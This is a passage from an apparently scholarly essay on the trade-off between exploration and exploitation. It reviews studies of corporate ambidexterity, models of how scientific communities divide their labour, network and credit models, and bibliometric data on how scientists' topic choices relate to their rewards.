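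A larger and more recent meta-analysis also challenges the assumption that exploration, exploitation or ambidexterity directly affects performance. *Ambidexterity and innovation* (Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,034 correlations from 330 studies and concluded that exploration and exploitation are related to performance through innovation, but that this doesn't hold for ambidexterity. The finding about exploration and exploitation is less informative than it sounds, because March listed innovation as part of exploration. The finding about ambidexterity does more to weaken the case for it, because it removes one plausible way ambidexterity might improve performance.

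There is better support for the idea that structure affects how well firms do both. In *Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 114 studies covering 33,492 organizations, Fourné and colleagues found that separate units helped firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high-technology industries. Service firms did better without separation, possibly because the employees who deal with customers also learn what new services they want. But these findings are about balance, which does not guarantee profitability.

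Most such studies also include little information about who in a firm does what. Zhang (2025), in *Ambidexterity and Firm Performance*, identifies the distribution of learning activities within firms as a largely neglected factor. A firm with one busy research unit and a firm where everybody experiments a little can have the same total score but may succeed or fail for different reasons.

### Survivors and loose definitions

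Surveys of ambidextrous firms leave out the companies that tried to both explore and exploit and went bankrupt. Suppose 100 firms try to do both and 100 specialize in one. Of the firms that try both, 60 close and the other 40 grow by 10% a year. Of the specialists, 20 close and the other 80 grow by 5% a year. A researcher who surveys the survivors will find that ambidextrous firms grow twice as fast as specialists, but will miss that firms that tried to do both were three times as likely to close.

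Case studies have a related problem, because the outcome they report depends on when the author stops following the company. In 1999 IBM's chief executive, Lou Gerstner, learned that a business unit under financial pressure had dropped a promising project. An internal study listed 29 technologies and businesses that IBM had developed without getting much value from them. For example, IBM had built the first commercial router, but Cisco came to dominate that market. In 2000 IBM set up a programme for emerging businesses and put experienced managers in charge, because younger ones had struggled to get help from the rest of the company. Snyder (2010) reports that these businesses added $15.2 billion to revenue between 2000 and 2005.

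By 2016, IBM's revenue had fallen for 14 quarters (Fortune, 2016). The programme may well have been a good idea, and revenue might have started to fall sooner without it. But someone choosing a model company would have been less likely to pick IBM in 2016 than in 2005.

It is also hard to say what would count as a failure of ambidexterity. O'Reilly and his co-authors, whose study of IBM Snyder was summarizing, cited other long-lived companies as examples of successful adaptation, including Ball, which started in 1880 making wooden buckets and now makes metal and plastic containers. Few companies survive that long without changing their products, so old companies will have both exploration and exploitation in their past. A fair test would classify companies as ambidextrous or not before anyone knows how well they did. This might be difficult even in principle if the two activities are as hard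 to tell apart as Zhou, Dekkers and Chia suggest in *Are James March's 'exploration' and 'exploitation' separable?*.

### The case for specializing

Perhaps individual companies don't need to both explore and exploit. Organizational ecologists, who apply evolutionary ideas to populations of companies, doubt that established firms can change much. As O'Reilly and Tushman describe this view, when conditions change, newcomers replace firms that fail to adapt. An economy could then renew itself even if none of its companies did. On this view, survival is largely a matter of luck, since the survivors happened to have the right features (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013).

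Markets can also combine specialists through trade, which doesn't require any firm to fail. A small company can make a discovery and sell it to a large one that is good at manufacturing. Whether this works better than one company doing both depends largely on whether people become more productive when more of them work on the same activity.

Suppose two firms have ten people each, and x people working on an activity produce x² units. If both firms split their staff evenly between exploration and exploitation, together they produce 50 units of each. If one firm only explores and the other only exploits, they produce 100 of each. But if output is the square root of x, splitting yields about 4.5 units of each and specializing only about 3.2. The first case is more likely when people improve with practice or can share equipment, and the second is more likely when a group soon runs through its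 best ideas.

Even in the first case, the two firms have to make a deal. Suppose a discovery would be worth $100 million to any of several manufacturers. If they bid against each other, the price will approach $100 million and the winner will gain little. If there is only one possible buyer, it may pay much less, but then fewer people will spend years looking for such discoveries. The buyer also needs staff who understand the discovery well enough to judge whether it works, and a company that has stopped exploring may no longer employ any.

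A firm that cannot explore depends on what others discover and are willing to sell. Johnson & Johnson, for example, was already the market leader when it brought out a disposable contact lens in 1987, and had little reason to help Ciba Vision compete. IBM bought other companies between 2000 and 2005, but these takeovers added 9% to its revenue, while its own emerging businesses added 19%. The comparison favours exploring internally, although it leaves out what each approach cost.

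Specialization therefore makes the most sense when discoveries are easy to evaluate and several sellers compete to supply them. Small firms may have to specialize because, as Snyder points out, a new business can usually afford to pursue only one thing, while a larger one can pursue several at once.

### The three forms in a research institution

A laboratory of ten researchers that wants to spend a fifth of its time exploring could assign two people to exploration permanently, give everyone one day a week for it, or have everyone explore for one year in five. Each plan provides ten researcher-years of exploration every five years.

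If the same two people always explore, the director can judge them by different standards and let them work for years on something that may fail. But if Kuhn was right, the anomalies that point to new theories mostly turn up in detailed work, which the other eight are doing. The explorers would need to hear about odd results before someone explained them away. They could also end up, like the staff of the *USA Today* website, with colleagues who have no reason to help them or use what they find.

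A free day each week lets the person who notices an odd result follow it up. It suits small experiments and calculations better than projects that need a new instrument or three months of uninterrupted work. It also tends to disappear before deadlines, particularly if the laboratory promotes people for results on their main projects.

A full year of exploring gives everyone a long stretch of time and frees all the equipment at once. This resembles the order that Liu and colleagues found in careers, where people often tried varied topics before concentrating on a few. However, a researcher who notices an anomaly just after the exploring year ends has to wait four years to explore it. Students and grants also have their own schedules, and a student who arrives in the exploring year may need publishable results sooner than exploratory work can produce them.

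The director could instead rotate two researchers at a time through a one-year exploratory group. Somebody would always be exploring, and everyone would have a turn within five years. Researchers would also bring the group recent experience of the laboratory's main work. But a year may be too short to become good at an unfamiliar method, so the laboratory could fall into a failure trap.

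## How rewards and communication keep a research community exploring

How much a scientific field explores depends largely on what its members hope to gain and what they hear from one another, since no director decides it.

Scientists who each choose sensibly can still divide their work badly. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined that on the morning of 23 April 1787 the evidence slightly favoured the phlogiston theory, which held that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. At noon, an experiment by Lavoisier shifted the evidence slightly in favour of his new chemistry. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all work on phlogiston until they heard the result and then all switch to Lavoisier's chemistry, even though the two theories were almost equally well supported.

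*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), by the philosopher Rogier De Langhe, illustrates the risk of every scientist choosing the same theory. Suppose two incompatible theories might lead to the structure of DNA, one with a 70% chance of success and the other with a 30% chance. If every scientist picks the first, the community runs a 30% risk of never finding the structure. With enough people on each theory, it would run almost no risk. Economists make a similar argument for running projects in parallel. According to *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, a single project is better only if concentrating effort has greater advantages than spreading the risk.

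Kitcher pointed out that scientists who want true beliefs for themselves have no reason to develop a theory they think is false. They have a reason to believe the better theory but work on the other only if they care about what the whole community finds out, or if they want something else, such as fame.

### Sharing a prize

Kitcher considered a community of selfish scientists. Whoever finds the structure of a molecule wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A scientist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so a crowded method becomes less attractive.

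In the simpler of Kitcher's two versions, a method with n people succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumed that at most one of the two methods can work. If k is large, the number of people on the better method settles near

n* = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂),

where N is the size of the community. With chances of 70% and 30%, about 70 out of 100 scientists end up on the better method. Kuhn thought it absurd to plan such a proportional division, but in Kitcher's community it comes about without a plan.

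The result depends heavily on k, as these figures for 100 scientists show:

| | Chance of success if k = 0.1 | Chance of success if k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 70.0% | 60.5% |
| Scientists compete for the prize | 98.3% (71 and 29 people) | 60.5% (100 and 0 people) |
| Best possible split | 99.4% (54 and 46 people) | 66.3% (71 and 29 people) |

When the methods respond quickly, selfishness brings the community close to the best result. It doesn't help at all when they respond slowly, because a lone scientist who switched to the weaker method would lower their chance of the prize from 0.605% to 0.594%, so nobody switches.

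Even in the good case, too many people choose the better method, because the prize rewards people for being in the right group whether or not the group needed them. The 71st person to choose it adds almost nothing to the chance that it succeeds, but still gets the same chance of winning as everyone else using it.

The scientists in Kitcher's model also know each method's odds of success, which real scientists don't. Kitcher defended this assumption as an idealization of scientists' rough sense that a method is overcrowded or unlikely to work. That seems fair for two established methods, but much less so for an idea nobody has tried. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticized Kitcher's model and its successors, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches without knowing beforehand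 which are good.

### When nobody wants to leave first

Many methods produce little until a minimum number of people work on them. To allow for this, Kitcher's second version makes a method's chance of success rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off as more people work on it.

If each method needs 20 people to reach its full potential and all 100 scientists use the better one, each has a 0.7% chance of winning the prize. A scientist who switched alone to the other method would have only about a 0.2% chance. But if four people switched together, each would have a 0.8% chance, and in a group of ten each would have a 1.5% chance. So no scientist has an incentive to switch first, even though several switching together would improve their chances.

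Kitcher found that this problem is worse in larger communities, assuming that the number of people a method needs grows with the size of the community. But in a community of 20 where a method needs only four people, a scientist who left on their own would raise their chance of winning from 3.5% to 4.7%.

His remedy was to have laboratory heads whose staff move with them. Some "local autocracy" can then make the whole community more flexible. The separate exploratory units that some companies set up can solve the same problem, because they give a new method enough people from the start.

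### Rewarding only the first discoverer

Under what sociologists call the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets little, however close they were. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), by the philosopher Michael Strevens, explains the rule as a way of dividing effort among research programmes for the benefit of society. The rule works well when a second success adds little to the first.

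Two programmes may both succeed, unlike Kitcher's methods. If their chances are 70% and 30% and independent of each other, there is a 79% chance that at least one succeeds and a 21% chance that both do. A rule that rewarded every success would therefore reward some discoveries that society already had. If only the first success counts, and each programme is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the stronger programme can expect 75% of the credit, rather than the 70% it would get if every success were rewarded. The priority rule therefore doesn't necessarily increase variety. In this example it draws people toward the stronger programme, because some of the weaker programme's successes would only repeat what the stronger one had found.

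Reaching the same result a second time is worth much more if the first result might be wrong. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the case for the priority rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the rule systematically discourages people from checking whether they do. A community could therefore explore a great deal without knowing which of its discoveries are real.

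The rule is also less strict in practice than in theory. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied more than 1,600 races to publish protein structures between 1999 and 2017. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that papers that came second were almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and got 21% fewer citations over five years, so the loser of a race gets about 44% of the two papers' citations. Joining a crowded race is therefore much less risky than if the winner took everything, and researchers have less reason to look elsewhere.

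In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) later considered several ways the system could fail by letting one programme attract far more researchers than it should.

### When credit goes to the wrong person

In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that quantum mechanics could not rest on a deeper deterministic theory, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964 and got the credit. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, use this case to argue that credit is given by individual scientists rather than by the community as a whole. Each scientist credits whomever they first hear about, and a reputation builds up from there.

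Their simulation has 100 scientists, two of whom make the same discovery at the same time. The others hear about it one by one through their contacts, and a discoverer wins if at least two-thirds of the community credit them. Newcomers tend to form links with people who already have many, so longer-standing members usually win. In one set of runs, members of a group that had entered the field early won 42.3% of contests against members of a later group, lost 16.7%, and tied the rest. This advantage could last indefinitely if the later group remained a small minority and people strongly preferred contacts from their own group.

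Rubin and Schneider then let scientists choose between two research programmes partly by how often people like themselves had received credit in each. The community started with the best division, 70 people in the stronger programme and 30 in the other, and quickly moved away from it.

This probably matters more for fairness than for the number of discoveries, at least in their example. With n of 100 people in the stronger programme, they set its chance of success at n/(n + 10) and the weaker programme's at (100 − n)/(150 − n). The best division gives a 92.2% chance of at least one success. Moving 20 people in either direction lowers it only to 91.7%, and putting everyone in the stronger programme lowers it to 90.9%. The loss from a poor division would be larger if the stronger programme were less likely to succeed by itself.

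### New theories from the same labour

Kitcher and Strevens assumed that the rival theories already exist. De Langhe objected that somebody has to create them, and that the people who could are the same ones who develop the old theories.

He combined two incentives that others had studied separately. Scientists gain from working on the same theory as their colleagues, because they can specialize and share tools. That incentive alone would keep them all on one theory forever. But they also want to contribute something new, and the easy and interesting questions in a theory run out, so without the gains from sharing a theory, each scientist would start their own.

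In De Langhe's model, the value of one more contribution to a theory is

(A + 1)^α / (P + 1),

where A is the number of scientists now working on it and P is the number of contributions they and others have already made. The exponent α measures how much scientists gain from working on the same thing. A new theory has no adopters and no contributions, so founding one is always worth 1.

With ten adopters and α = 2, the numerator is 11² = 121. The value of contributing to the old theory therefore falls below 1 once past contributions exceed 120. The change is gradual, because scientists in the model choose among their options with probabilities proportional to value:

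| Past contributions | Value of contributing to the old theory | Chance that a scientist founds a new one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 8% |
| 55 | 2.2 | 32% |
| 120 | 1 | 50% |
| 241 | 0.5 | 67% |

Ten scientists who each make one contribution per round reach the threshold of 120 contributions after 12 rounds. With 20 scientists, the threshold is 440, which takes 22 rounds, so a larger community stays with a theory longer. If α is 1, ten scientists reach the threshold after one round.

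De Langhe described three phases in the life of a theory. During growth, each new adopter makes the theory more attractive to others. During stagnation, everyone has joined and the good questions are running out, but a scientist who leaves still has little to offer anyone who might follow. Decline begins when the theory's value drops below 1, and it is self-reinforcing. If two of a theory's ten adopters leave after 120 contributions, its value falls to 0.67. If those two have each made one contribution to a new theory, the next contribution to the new theory is worth 3.

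The community thus alternates between long periods of agreement and shorter periods of searching, much as Kuhn described, although nobody decides when to switch. No theory can dominate forever, because the number of contributions can keep growing after the number of adopters reaches its limit.

De Langhe also compared this adaptive community with others in which a fixed share of the scientists always explored. With 1,000 scientists, 100 rounds and α = 2.5, the adaptive community produced more total value than a community with any fixed share from 0% to 100%. The community without explorers did well at first but couldn't sustain this. The community of only explorers kept growing, but it had as many theories as scientists and gained nothing from specialization.

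When specialization brought too little benefit (when α was too small), however, a community did best if everyone explored all the time. De Langhe suggested that this might explain why fields without textbooks, standard methods and shared tools are organized so differently from fields that have them. The same reasoning offers another interpretation of the rival schools in optics before Newton, whose members may have lost little by disagreeing because they had few tools to share.

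The model makes exploring look easier than it is. Every attempt to found a theory succeeds, and every new theory has the same potential as the last. Theories in the model decline because scientists use them up, whereas Kuhn's paradigms face crises because observations don't match their predictions. The model's scientists also notice at once when returns begin to fall, but people in a competency trap see no decline that would prompt them to leave. The model gives a good reason not to fix the share of explorers permanently, but its numbers can't be used to decide when a real field should change that share.

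People who only copy whoever is doing well may stop exploring altogether. *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Mintz and Fu, 2022) simulates populations in which successful behaviour spreads and the tendency to explore can evolve. In several simple games that tendency usually declined, even where more exploration would have made the population better off. In one of these games, the prisoner's dilemma, exploration helps only by randomly moving people away from the selfish choice, without anyone discovering anything. The result is therefore more useful for understanding how imitation can reduce exploration than for estimating how much a science would lose.

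### Why less contact can help

Scientists also influence each other through the results they share. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) outlines the usual way of modelling this. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the approach in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman brought it into the philosophy of science in 2007. In these models, each scientist chooses between two options, such as two treatments for a disease, and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. The community tends to agree over time, but it may settle on the worse option.

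An example shows how sharing results can cause this. Five laboratories each run one trial of a new treatment that is better than the standard one, but each trial has a 40% chance of suggesting otherwise. If the laboratories pool their results and follow the majority, there is a 32% chance that all of them return to the standard treatment. Nobody collects more evidence about the new one, so they never discover the mistake. If each laboratory relies only on its own trial, the chance that all five give up on the new treatment is 1%. Those that continue with it will gather more evidence and can convince the others later.

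Isolated laboratories also persist longer with worse treatments, but they keep collecting results and eventually find out that the treatments are worse. Mistaken rejections last, as in the hot stove effect, because laboratories stop collecting results on treatments they have rejected.

In several simulations, limited contact preserved a variety of ideas for long enough to produce better answers. In one by David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007), people copied better solutions from their contacts and otherwise tried small changes of their own. Well-connected groups did better at first but worse in the long run. Zollman (2010) found a similar benefit for scientists choosing between two options and called their temporary disagreement "transient diversity". In Fang, Lee and Schilling's (2010) version of March's model, an organization learned most when its subgroups were partly isolated from each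 other. Slow socialization helps in March's original model because it also preserves variety.

Management researchers and philosophers seem to have reached this result independently. Lazer and Friedman published in a management journal in the same year that Zollman adapted the economists' model, and the two models work quite differently. The arguments about rewards have more mixed origins. Kitcher credited Kuhn with posing the problem, and De Langhe drew on economists' work on how one technical standard comes to dominate.

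The simulations' agreement is encouraging but not decisive, because in all of them people readily give up their own approach when someone else's looks better. If real scientists are more stubborn, a community may keep its variety of approaches even when everyone hears about everyone else's work.

### How narrow the conditions are

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) re-examined Zollman's model and found that limited contact between scientists helps only in a narrow range of cases, where the problem is hard because there are few scientists, their trials are small, and the two options are close in quality.

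Changing the numbers in the example with the laboratories shows why:

| | Chance that all give up if they pool results | Chance that all give up if they work separately |
|---|---|---|
| 5 laboratories, 40% chance of a misleading trial | 32% | 1% |
| 25 laboratories, 40% chance | 15% | almost 0 |
| 5 laboratories, 10% chance | 0.9% | almost 0 |

With bigger and more reliable trials, pooling results rarely leads the laboratories to the wrong answer, and working separately mostly delays agreement on the right one. If patients need a treatment now, that delay could easily do more harm than the mistake that working separately prevents. A field with many groups and good data therefore has little to gain from restricting contact. The case for restricting it is stronger in a small field where experiments are expensive and results are noisy.

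### Experiments with people

Experiments have produced mixed results. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had people in online networks of 16 search a hidden map for the places with the highest scores. Players could see where their contacts had searched and the scores they had found. Mason and Watts designed the map with the features that were supposed to favour poorly connected groups, but the well-connected groups did better. The players copied less mechanically than simulated agents do, and their network affected how much they explored.

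Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) got the opposite result with a different task, in which small groups combined ingredients to make increasingly complex products. Groups with only partial contact between members developed more varied and more complex products than groups in which everyone could see everything.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. On Mason and Watts's map, a group needed only one member to find the best spot, and good communication let the others follow quickly. In Derex and Boyd's task, the best products combined things people had developed along separate lines, so a group that settled early on one line lost the parts it would need later. Much scientific work involves both kinds of problem, so neither experiment shows how closely connected a research field should be.

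A field experiment with 733 programmers came closer to real research. According to *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020), Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani had them compete to develop an algorithm, either with or without access to each other's work. Those without access tried a much wider range of approaches. This supports the claim that contact reduces variety, but more variety doesn't necessarily lead to a better algorithm.

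*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) studied claims about how drugs affect genes, treating the scientists who had published on each claim as a community. More densely connected communities used less varied experimental designs, and their findings were less likely to replicate. Close contact may have caused this, but scientists who already prefer the same methods are also more likely to work together.

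### Sharing predictions or sharing verdicts

How much contact researchers have may matter less than what they tell each other. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models scientists who keep two rival theories in mind. These scientists can tell each other what each theory predicts, how strongly they favour it, or both.

The theories are simplified versions of the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning. They start with the same expectation about how much gas a burning material takes up, but the phlogiston theory predicts that the material gets lighter and the oxygen theory that it gets heavier. In one simulation, where the material got heavier, eight scientists observed the gas and eight observed the mass. When they shared only their predictions, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen, although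 the two groups were in regular contact. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen.

In another simulation, 16 scientists saw all the evidence, which first supported phlogiston and later oxygen. They didn't switch immediately, because the new results had to outweigh the earlier evidence for phlogiston. Before switching, individual scientists became unsure which theory to favour, which Hallgren and colleagues compare to a crisis in science.

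Sharing verdicts helped here because the mass observers had the better evidence and were right. If a confident group had been wrong, sharing verdicts would presumably have spread its mistake. Scientists who want to preserve a rival theory for a while could therefore exchange data and predictions freely but wait longer to announce which theory they favour. This would avoid much of the harm of isolation, since everyone would still have the others' results. The laboratories in the earlier example would gain less from this approach, because each could work out the majority verdict from the shared data.

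Hallgren and colleagues also apply the idea to AI systems used in research. They argue that such systems should be able to hold more than one theory and communicate how strongly they support each, because systems that can't may narrow the range of ideas scientists pursue.

*The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023) considers how to apply these ideas in a large scientific project, the planned successor to the network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole. It recommends mechanisms that encourage transient diversity, warns against enforcing consensus, and proposes mapping who communicates with whom in the new collaboration. An earlier analysis of this kind found smaller communities within a fairly dense network, which was less hierarchical than the collaboration's top-down management would suggest.

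## What data on scientists' choices show

Models of research communities can show how rewards and communication might affect exploration. Researchers have classified millions of published papers to find out how much scientists actually explore and whether exploring benefits them. Exploration often fails, and nearly all of these studies miss many of the failures because failed projects seldom produce papers.

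### Familiar and unfamiliar chemicals

Foster and colleagues used 6.5 million abstracts of biomedical papers from a database in which the US National Library of Medicine tags each paper with the chemicals it discusses. If two chemicals appeared in the same paper, they counted this as a link. They then sorted the links that appeared between 1983 and 2008 into three types:

- A repeat joins two chemicals that an earlier paper had already linked.
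- A new link joins two known chemicals for the first time.
- A jump involves a chemical that no earlier paper in the network had included.

Repeats made up 85.8% of the total, new links 12.4% and jumps 1.8%. These shares hardly changed, even though the ratio of untried pairs of known chemicals to known links rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists weren't taking full advantage of the new possibilities, even if most of the untried pairs weren't worth studying. That may be right, but nobody knows how many of the pairs were worth studying.

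The 85.8% is a share of links, not papers. A paper with ten chemicals contributes 45 links and a paper with two contributes one, so long lists of familiar chemicals have a large effect on the figure. Some links are also accidental, because two chemicals can appear in the same paper without having much to do with each other.

Foster and colleagues classified whole papers to see whether novelty was rewarded. They called a paper a "jump" if it had at least one new chemical, "new" if it had a new link but no new chemical, and a "repeat" otherwise. More novel papers received more citations on average, but their citation counts also varied more.

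A scientist's project may not lead to a paper, so its expected number of citations is its chance of publication multiplied by the average for published papers of that type. A new project therefore has at least as many expected citations as a repeat if its chance of publication is at least 8.38/11.00, or 76%, of the repeat's.

| Type of project | Average citations if published | Success needed, relative to a repeat | Success needed if repeats succeed 90% of the time |
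|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 100% | 90% |
| New | 11.00 | 76% | 69% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 65% | 58% |

### Projects that never became papers

Foster and colleagues couldn't observe the chance of success, because every project in their data had produced a paper. They thought new projects were probably more than 24% less likely to succeed than repeats, and jumps more than 35% less likely, so they concluded that safe projects probably yield more citations on average. This is plausible, but it rests on a guess about success rates. If new projects succeed 70% as often as repeats, they yield 7.7 citations for every 8.38 from a repeat. At 80%, they yield 8.8 and are the better choice.

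The calculation also assumes that a failed project produces nothing publishable. A chemist who tries to make a new compound and fails may still publish a paper on the familiar compounds used along the way. That paper would count as a repeat, although it came from a risky project. If this happens often, the calculation overstates how much scientists lose by taking risks.

Studies of submitted manuscripts include some of the failures that studies of published papers miss. In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined peer review at 49 journals and found that reviewers' recommendations were only weakly related to a manuscript's novelty, so reviewers at these journals don't seem to stop novel projects. More novel work also received more citations in its first year. The study leaves out projects that scientists gave up before writing anything.

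If safe projects do bring greater rewards, it is puzzling that scientists take as many risks as they do. Foster and colleagues suggested that some take risks in the hope of extraordinary success. Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical authors did. But a list of prize winners leaves out everyone who took such risks and failed, and winners may also have had large laboratories that could withstand a few failures.

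### Physicists who move, but not far

Foster and colleagues measured novelty against everything in the database. Comparing scientists' work with their own earlier work gives a different result. *Explore with caution* compares the topics that about 181,000 physicists worked on in their first and last years of publishing between 1980 and 2006. When physics was divided into 69 topics, the most common result was an almost complete change, and the second most common was almost no change. When it was divided into ten broad areas, most physicists had stayed where they started.

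A scientist who moves from one kind of magnet to another therefore counts as an explorer on the finer scale and an exploiter on the coarser one. The two extremes may also look more common than they are, because someone with only one paper in each year can easily score as having changed everything or nothing.

Physicists with careers of less than four years were more likely to stay on their first topic, perhaps because students work on their supervisors' problems. Particle physicists, nuclear physicists and astronomers changed topics less than people who studied solids or atoms, which may reflect their dependence on large specialized facilities. One topic had the highest rate of exploration only because the classification's 1995 edition had dropped it, so everyone who worked on it had to start using other codes.

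### Machine learning after 2012

These studies cover periods in which most fields changed gradually. In machine learning, however, the accepted methods changed within a few years. In 2012 a program called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals on a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs. It used deep learning, in which a program called a neural network learns from examples by adjusting numbers arranged in many layers. Researchers had discussed neural networks for decades, but most of the field thought they needed too much computing power and lacked theoretical elegance. After AlexNet, neural networks displaced many of the statistical methods the field had relied on.

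In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of the field's two main conferences between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at the same conferences until 2022.

For each year, Bao and colleagues compared the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers with those of earlier ones. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar numbers. The measure of persistence based on this comparison runs from 0 to 100 and averaged about 41. It covers methods as well as subjects, so someone who applied deep learning to an old problem would count as having moved. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year.

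From 2013 on, a 10-point increase in persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. These estimates control for stable differences between researchers, changes that affected everyone in a given year, and each researcher's coauthors and previous results.

The effect on citations is small. Suppose a researcher publishes two papers a year that rank at the 50th percentile. With 10 more points of persistence, the estimates imply 2.28 papers at about the 48th percentile. Multiplying papers by rank gives 110 instead of 100, so by that measure the researcher does better by persisting. Bao and colleagues found that this product rose with persistence. A researcher whose university counts papers could reasonably have decided not to switch.

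Researchers who had recently published the most, and members of large, long-standing teams, tended to stay closest to their earlier work. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with about 3 more points of persistence. This fits a success trap, since the most productive researchers had the most output to lose by retraining.

### Did staying put cause the lower rank?

The timing suggests that deep learning is part of the reason persistent researchers fell behind. They showed no sign of falling behind before 2013, and the difference stayed near zero until 2015. It then grew to about 2.8 percentile points for every 10 points of persistence by 2022.

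But researchers chose whether to move, and those who moved furthest may have had the most to gain. For example, a statistician who already wrote fast code for graphics processors could have learned deep learning more easily than a colleague who proved theorems, and the colleague might not have gained anything by making the same move.

Persistent researchers may also have received fewer citations because their topics were going out of fashion. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year, and the citation penalty for persistence shrank by about a fifth. They also matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. On average, the more persistent researcher in each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one percentile point lower on average, a difference small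 enough to be due to chance.

These data also leave out failed projects. A researcher who switched to deep learning and couldn't get a paper into either conference has no citation rank for that year. If ten people switch and only the best three are accepted, the average rank of the accepted papers may be high even though switching was a bad decision for most of them. The main estimate for citations uses only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers, because it requires papers from the same person in several years.

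Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had worked on neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues preferred other methods. After 2013 they could stay close to their earlier work and still be at the centre of the field. In the data, researchers whose earlier papers were already close to deep learning published more after 2013 than similar researchers whose papers weren't. Persistence presumably hurt citations when researchers stayed with a method that the field was abandoning, and in 2005 few people could have said which method that would be.

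### The cost of changing fields

Outside such upheavals, scientists who move away from their earlier work usually get worse results. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein and several colleagues found that a paper's impact declines the further its authors have moved from their previous work. A reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the benefits of moving deserved more attention. The reviewer added that the rewards might arrive later, which is how March described the returns to exploration.

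*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when biomedical researchers became more specialized by one standard deviation, their papers received about 26% more citations. The benefit was smaller for researchers later in their careers, but specialization never became a disadvantage.

Established scientists who change fields leave behind expertise, a reputation and useful contacts. Students have less to lose, so one might expect a change of field to set them back less. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree.

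Changing subject by an average distance lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%, about the same effect as an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Among students who enrolled, those who had changed subject by that distance graduated more slowly, at a rate 10.7% lower at any given time. They published about as much as other students, were cited about as often, and were no more likely to be among the most successful.

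These students had already passed a slightly stricter selection, so the average applicant who wanted to change subjects might have struggled more. On the other hand, Xiang and colleagues looked only at early publications, and a physicist who moves into biology may need longer than a doctorate to make use of both subjects. A setback for the student also doesn't show that the field loses, since a biology department may benefit from having one physicist even if that physicist takes an extra year to graduate.

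The penalty for changing fields is compatible with the results from machine learning. Most people who change fields enter one that is new to them and isn't growing especially fast, whereas the machine learning researchers who moved were mostly following a shift within their own field. They could keep their colleagues and conferences, and the people who judged their papers were making the same shift.

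### Exploring first and concentrating later

Studies that score papers one at a time can miss a benefit that depends on their order. A scientist may write several poorly received papers on unfamiliar topics, find a topic worth pursuing, and do much better work on it later. The group in the bandit example also expected to lose in the first period and gain afterwards.

Liu and colleagues looked for such sequences around hot streaks, periods in which a person's most successful work comes close together. Their data covered 20,040 scientists, 2,128 artists and 4,337 film directors. They identified stretches of unusually varied work and stretches of unusually focused work, and checked how often a hot streak began when a person switched from one to the other.

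A hot streak was 19.2% more likely to begin when scientists moved from varied work to focused work than at a random point in the same careers. An increase of that size would raise a 10% chance to about 12%. The increase was 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. A hot streak was less likely than usual to begin when people did varied work without focusing afterward, or focused without doing varied work first.

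John Fenn's career followed this pattern. He worked on an unusually wide range of topics before concentrating on electrospray ionization, a way of turning large molecules into charged particles so that chemists can weigh them. This work won him a share of the 2002 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Scientists also tended to explore in small teams and exploit in larger ones. The topic they settled on was less likely to be the most recent, the most popular or the most cited of those they had tried. They seem to have chosen with some care instead of staying with whatever had attracted attention first.

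Success may cause focused work as well as result from it. Someone who has just made an important discovery has good reason to write more papers about it, and other scientists will cite those papers too. Liu and colleagues controlled for career stage and several other differences between people, but a scientist told to explore for three years and then focus may still not get a hot streak.

### Funding that tolerates early failure

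Most evidence on careers comes from scientists who chose for themselves how much to explore. Funders can change the incentives, so researchers can study whether scientists explore more when failure hurts them less.

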